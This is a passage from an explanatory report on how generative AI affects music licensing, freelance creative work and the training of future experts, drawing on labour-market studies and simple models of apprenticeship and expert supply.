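Record companies first sued AI music generators and then began making deals with them. Universal Music settled with the generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with its rival Suno the following month. Both settlements included agreements to license music. The entertainment-data company Luminate describes two broad kinds of deal, those to develop tools for professionals and those to pay for training data or the right to imitate an artist's style or likeness.

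Music libraries usually own their tracks outright, so an AI company can get thousands of tracks from one seller. *Production Libraries Are Licensing to AI Companies* says the deals appeal to libraries too, because AI companies look like ideal new customers. But the Production Music Association's *AI Training Licenses* warns that a model can't unlearn what it has learned from a catalogue. It can go on producing similar music, at a lower price or for free, without paying the library again.

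A single library may gain little by refusing to license its music for AI training. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from licences and an AI company offers $200,000 to train on its music. If the library refuses, the company can train on similar tracks from other libraries and win over the same customers. Each library then has a reason to accept, even if all of them would be better off refusing together. Composers are in an even weaker position. Those who sold their rights outright may have no say in the deal and no share of the money unless their contract provides for one. Payments for training data didn't make up for Shutterstock's lost customers, and they might not make up for the libraries' losses either.

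### Broadcast and commissioned music

Nearly all this evidence concerns the low tier, music for online videos and cheap subscriptions. On better-paid licensing, Cyanite, which sells music-search software, reports a survey of 144 music supervisors, film-makers, advertisers and producers. Ninety-seven percent wanted labels on AI music, but only about half said they would work exclusively with human-made music. The respondents were professional contacts of two music-licensing companies, MediaTracks and Marmoset, and people who say they prefer human work don't always pay more for it. Still, a substantial minority of these professionals seem open to AI tracks.

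The evidence on commissioned scores is even thinner. Experts interviewed by CISAC's consultants in 2024 thought AI music wasn't yet good enough to replace expensive commissions. They expected it to spread to films, series and games by 2028, except for big-budget projects whose producers want a famous composer's name. This fits the quality model, but it is only a forecast.

No causal study has measured what AI does to music licensing or to composers' pay. The freelance studies don't show this either, because their data end before Suno and Udio were widely available. Cue sheets may be the best existing data for such a study. These are lists of every piece of music in a programme, which producers send to collecting societies. Researchers could use them to compare instrumental background music, which AI generators do well, with well-known songs in the same programmes. They could also check whether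 the composers who lost airtime had been writing cheap library tracks or original scores.

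## Beginner work and the later supply of experts

A young composer who writes cheap library tracks earns a little money and gets practice for better-paid work. Simple logos and short translations may do the same for designers and translators. If AI takes over such jobs, the high end could shrink years later because too few people have learned the skills it requires, even if demand doesn't fall. Most of the figures below are counts of workers or new hires, and hardly any measure skill.

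### The argument and its timing

A *skill pipeline* is the sequence of paid beginner and middling work through which people become experts. The argument that AI will damage it has four steps:

1. Small paid jobs train people.
2. AI takes the small jobs.
3. Fewer people get far enough to become experts.
4. Experts retire faster than new ones replace them, so the high tier shrinks even if demand holds.

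*The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people develop judgment through "productive struggle", which means explaining things, correcting their own errors and reasoning under uncertainty. Its examples of experts are senior scientists, doctors and judges. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, makes a similar argument about the early jobs in which people develop taste and craft, and calls their loss the "Apprenticeship Gap".

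Any such loss would take a long time to appear. Suppose 1,000 people enter a trade each year, 10 percent of them become experts after ten years, and experts then work for twenty years. The trade gains 100 experts a year and has 2,000 in total. Now suppose entry falls permanently by 40 percent.

| Years after the fall in entry | New experts per year | Experts in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
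| 20 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 30 and later | 60 | 1,200 |

If entry fell in 2023, the number of experts would start to drop in 2033 and reach its lowest level in 2053, so data collected since 2022 can't show this loss yet. A shortage of beginners also can't explain why a trade has already lost experts by 2026, and lost demand is a much more likely reason.

The supply of experts would fall sooner if AI also took mid-level work. Someone who was halfway through those ten years in 2023 and gave up would otherwise have become an expert by 2028.

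The size of the loss depends on who stays away. The example assumes that the 400 missing entrants were as likely to become experts as the other 600. If only 4 percent of the 400 would have become experts, compared with 14 percent of the 600, the trade would still gain 84 experts a year and end up with 1,680 instead of 1,200.

### How beginners pay for their training

Employers have a reason not to train people in general skills, because a rival can hire them afterwards. Professional firms got round this by billing clients for beginners' routine work, the economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, and that income covered the cost of the training.

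*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens when AI can do the routine work of beginners. In the model, an apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work for less than their work is worth in exchange. AI weakens this arrangement because the simplest work no longer has value to trade for training. But AI can also strengthen it by making fully trained people more productive, which leaves apprentices more to learn and more valuable work to do while they learn.

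The outcome depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified example with invented figures shows where *e* comes from. A firm keeps everything its apprentice produces during training. The apprentice can leave at any time and earn the full value of their output elsewhere, so the firm has to teach fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If apprentices discount future income at 20 percent a year (compounded continuously), their output has to grow at that rate. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but the apprentice has to start from a lower level of output. The firm profits most when the apprentice starts at 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of a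 trained person's output and reaches full output in five years. If AI can already match that starting level, training has to start at a higher level of output and ends sooner.

| Yearly output AI can match | Trained person's yearly output | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | – | 5.0 years | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
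| $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | $552,000 |

The last column is the value of the apprentice's work at the start of training. If training also costs the firm $250,000 of senior staff's time, the firm in the third row would stop taking apprentices. In the fourth row the ratio is below *e*, yet training pays better than it did before AI because a trained person now produces much more. Training is therefore safe whenever the ratio is above *e*, but it can also continue when the ratio is lower.

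Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes how junior lawyers who start on advanced work finish their training sooner, which leaves law firm partners less time to profit from them. Juniors benefit from learning faster, but this can make firms less willing to hire them.

The model fits a design studio or a translation agency with junior staff better than it fits a freelance platform. A restaurant owner who pays $50 for a logo doesn't train the designer in return for cheap work. Freelancers mostly train themselves at their own expense, and they can lose the jobs they learn from to AI without any employer deciding to stop training people.

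### Whom beginners learn from

The next generation of experts could be less skilled even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a profession in which each beginner works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

Suppose there are 12 beginners and each expert needs three of them, so the best four experts train everyone. If automation means each expert needs only two, the same 12 beginners work for the best six experts, and four of them now learn from the fifth and sixth best. Those four become weaker experts and pass on less to the beginners they later train.

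Total output still rises at first, because machines do the automated tasks better and two more experts have the staff they need to produce something. In Ide's illustrative example, output rises by 68 percent. The advantage over a world without the extra automation then shrinks with each generation and disappears after about three. These numbers aren't a forecast for any real profession.

Beginners who lose their places with the best experts would pay to keep those places, but they can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, and wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore have too little reason to keep the places open.

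Ide also describes conditions that reverse the result. If AI saves an expert so much supervision that they can run two projects at once, with two beginners on each, every top expert trains four people instead of three. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm either. An illustrator's assistant probably loses little learning when software resizes the files, but much more when it makes the first sketches. A count of junior jobs would not show that loss. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits the loss of places better than the expansion, but acknowledges that it doesn't show where the displaced juniors went.

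### Junior hiring since 2022

Several studies have tested whether employers are hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares employment by age across occupations with different levels of AI exposure, using records from the US payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

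Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. If AI caused the whole gap and entry stayed 19 percent lower, the trade in the example would have 1,810 experts after 20 years and 1,620 after 30.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample also covers only full-time employees, so it excludes freelance illustrators, translators and composers.

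Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They used the online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023, again mainly because of slower hiring. Senior employment showed no break in its trend.

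Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm rules out many other explanations, such as a general slump at technology companies. But the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, hiring could recover, and a short dip would do far less damage than the permanent cut in the example.

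In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalism, marketing and software development, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

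The Danish data are good evidence that encouraging staff to use chatbots didn't lead employers to drop beginners in the first two years, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on beginners at all. About 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, which weakens the comparison between employers that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. Firms in either group could also have held back on hiring because they expected better AI the next year. The American adopters, which had advertised for specialists, had probably gone further with AI than a typical Danish workplace that recommended ChatGPT.

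The timing is also disputed. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell much more for juniors than for seniors, but that the gap opened in 2021 and 2022, with no break when ChatGPT came out. They could explain the gap by how suitable the jobs were for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to their pre-pandemic position, and that they fell below it afterwards. The gap they measure has also kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, and it remains when they control for remote work. The first study measures job advertisements and the second measures employment, and a firm can advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people.

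Other recent results are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports on a comparison of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI in Norway, where 35 percent of workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

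The number of beginners training to become experts can fall even while the unemployment rate holds steady. A graduate who wanted to be a copywriter and now works in a shop counts as employed but isn't learning to write copy. Irwin and Brown (2026) point out in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

### What freelancers say about learning

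None of these employment studies shows what beginners learn from the work that remains, but interviews give some idea. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Naim Bin Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Of those 16, 11 said the losses fell on other people, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or workers in another field.

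Their accounts describe two ways beginners might lose the chance to advance to expert work. First, some basic jobs had disappeared or paid very little. One student had left graphic design because AI could do the basic tasks in two minutes, and said designers who once refused to make a logo for less than $5 now charged $1 to $3. Second, other clients still hired people, but for work beginners couldn't do. A web developer said clients often built 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI and then needed a fairly senior developer to finish it.

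This is evidence of what freelancers believe, and most of those who thought beginners were suffering were describing other people's situations. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Hasan treats the conclusion that entry routes are closing as a hypothesis to test.

*From Producing to Validating*, a position paper by Nakul Rajpal, argues that content writers who now correct AI drafts spend hours removing machine errors instead of learning to write. Rajpal also expects better AI to take over the correcting, leaving them with neither their old skill nor a new one. The paper draws partly on Rajpal's unfinished interviews with freelancers and gives no sample size. It doesn't test anyone's writing before and after they start correcting AI drafts, so it can't show that skills have declined.

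Rajpal also cites research finding that freelancers used AI to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar skills, but didn't trust it as their main teacher because its answers were inconsistent and took time to check. They learned whatever would keep them in work that month, which is a poor way to build expertise that takes ten years.

Correcting drafts could still teach something. Rajpal says that spotting a fluent but wrong sentence takes skill, and a beginner who compares a hundred drafts with a senior translator's corrections might learn it quickly. A freelancer who never hears what was wrong with the files they send off probably won't.

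### Whether small jobs trained the experts

The pipeline argument depends on people having once risen from cheap gigs to elite work. If magazine illustrators mostly came through art schools and studios, and legal translators through law firms and agencies, losing cheap gigs like $5 logos would hardly affect the supply of either.

Research on other professions suggests that beginners learn a great deal from working near experts. Ide cites a study of young software engineers who received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same building as experienced colleagues. Spanish records show that young people who happened to start at larger firms earned more for years afterwards, apparently in part because they learned more there. A freelancer who designs logos alone at home has few such chances to learn. Losing junior jobs at studios and agencies could therefore reduce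 the later supply of experts more than losing a much larger number of gigs.

Many people who try platform work don't stay long enough to learn much. Few of the bidders in Liu and colleagues' data were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. Some who left may have found better work, but most had probably never won enough jobs to count as training.

Platform studies only partly support the second step of the argument. Short jobs in writing and translation fell most, but posts asking for novices in that work rose slightly in Teutloff and colleagues' data, so a drop in small jobs doesn't necessarily mean less work for beginners.

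These studies don't predict the number of experts in 2040. Liu and colleagues could count newcomers who placed a first bid but couldn't track what became of them. Siddiq and Zhang's data runs to 2026 but includes only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022, so it leaves out anyone who started later. Hasan suggests tracking the share of jobs that new accounts win. That would show whether newcomers still get started, but researchers would also have to follow them after they leave the platform, because the best careers in these markets often continue elsewhere.

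### Whether AI could train people faster

AI may keep beginners from getting started, but it may also help them become experts sooner. The customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* improved months faster with an AI assistant. They kept some of their gains when they worked without AI, as did the less educated adults in the Argentine trial.

In the example, 600 entrants would produce 100 experts a year if AI raised the share who succeed from 10 to 16.7 percent. Faster training would also increase the number of experts. If people became experts after five years instead of ten and retired at the same age, each would work as an expert for 25 years, and 60 new experts a year would maintain 1,500 experts instead of 1,200.

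The existing trials are far from showing this. They lasted minutes or months and tested fairly simple work, while the people in the example take ten years to reach the top. Some of the gains also came from handing in AI output unchanged, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting". A translator who did this for ten years would not learn to translate well, even though the thousands of pages they handed in would be good.

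Humlum and Vestergaard offer weak evidence that AI helps workers enter new occupations. Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. But they most often moved into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. People who pick up new tools quickly might also have found better jobs anyway.

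Faster learning can also make a firm less willing to hire beginners, as with the junior lawyers. Beginners could therefore learn very well from AI and still find no firm that wants to employ them.

### Whether scarcity would correct itself

If experts became scarce, their pay should rise and attract more beginners. Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks became fewer and better paid when computers took over their simpler tasks, which is a precedent for the rise in pay.

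The second half takes a long time. Suppose that by year 15 of the example, pay has risen enough to bring entry back to 1,000 a year. Those entrants become experts in year 25, when the trade is down to 1,400 experts. The number doesn't return to 2,000 until year 45. Beginners who could foresee the shortage would start earlier, but they would have to commit ten years to the trade while clients were buying less beginner work. If Siddiq and Zhang are right that clients on Upwork now put less weight on skill, beginners there currently see less reward for becoming skilled.

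Higher pay for experts also doesn't help beginners who can't afford years of low income and can't borrow to get through them. In both models of training, beginners can't borrow. Silicon Continent suggests sharing the cost, citing Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 percent of wages when firms provide certified training. *Dream machine* notes that many new schemes in the creative industries, such as the British government's free AI training, teach people to use AI and don't replace years of practice in a craft.

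Some markets could recover much faster. An English magazine can commission illustrators from anywhere, and experts can postpone retirement if the pay is good enough. A court that needs certified interpreters in a rare language has fewer alternatives.

### Whether AI reaches the top first

Having fewer experts in the future matters only if buyers still need as many as before. With unchanged demand, 1,200 experts can do the work of 2,000 if each gets 67 percent more done. The translators in Merali's experiment worked about 45 percent faster with AI. At that speed, the 1,600 experts left in year 20 could do as much as 2,320 did before, so there would be no shortage. The 1,200 left in year 30 could do the work of 1,740, which would be less than the 2,000 needed, but only if AI had stopped improving decades earlier.

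That is very unlikely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's score on a set of software-engineering tests from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and the shortage of experts in the example wouldn't begin until 2033. If AI can do most elite translation or illustration by then, experts will still have lost their paid work, but because demand fell, and the missing beginners will have made little difference to buyers.

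The pipeline argument is stronger where people still want a human to check the work or take responsibility for it. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold": people above it can judge what AI produces, while people below it only compete with it. As AI improves, this threshold rises, and beginners must learn more before they become useful. If a hospital let AI translate its dosage labels but required a qualified translator to approve each one, the translators would need the skill to catch a rare mistake in a fluent text, despite having had much less practice at translating.
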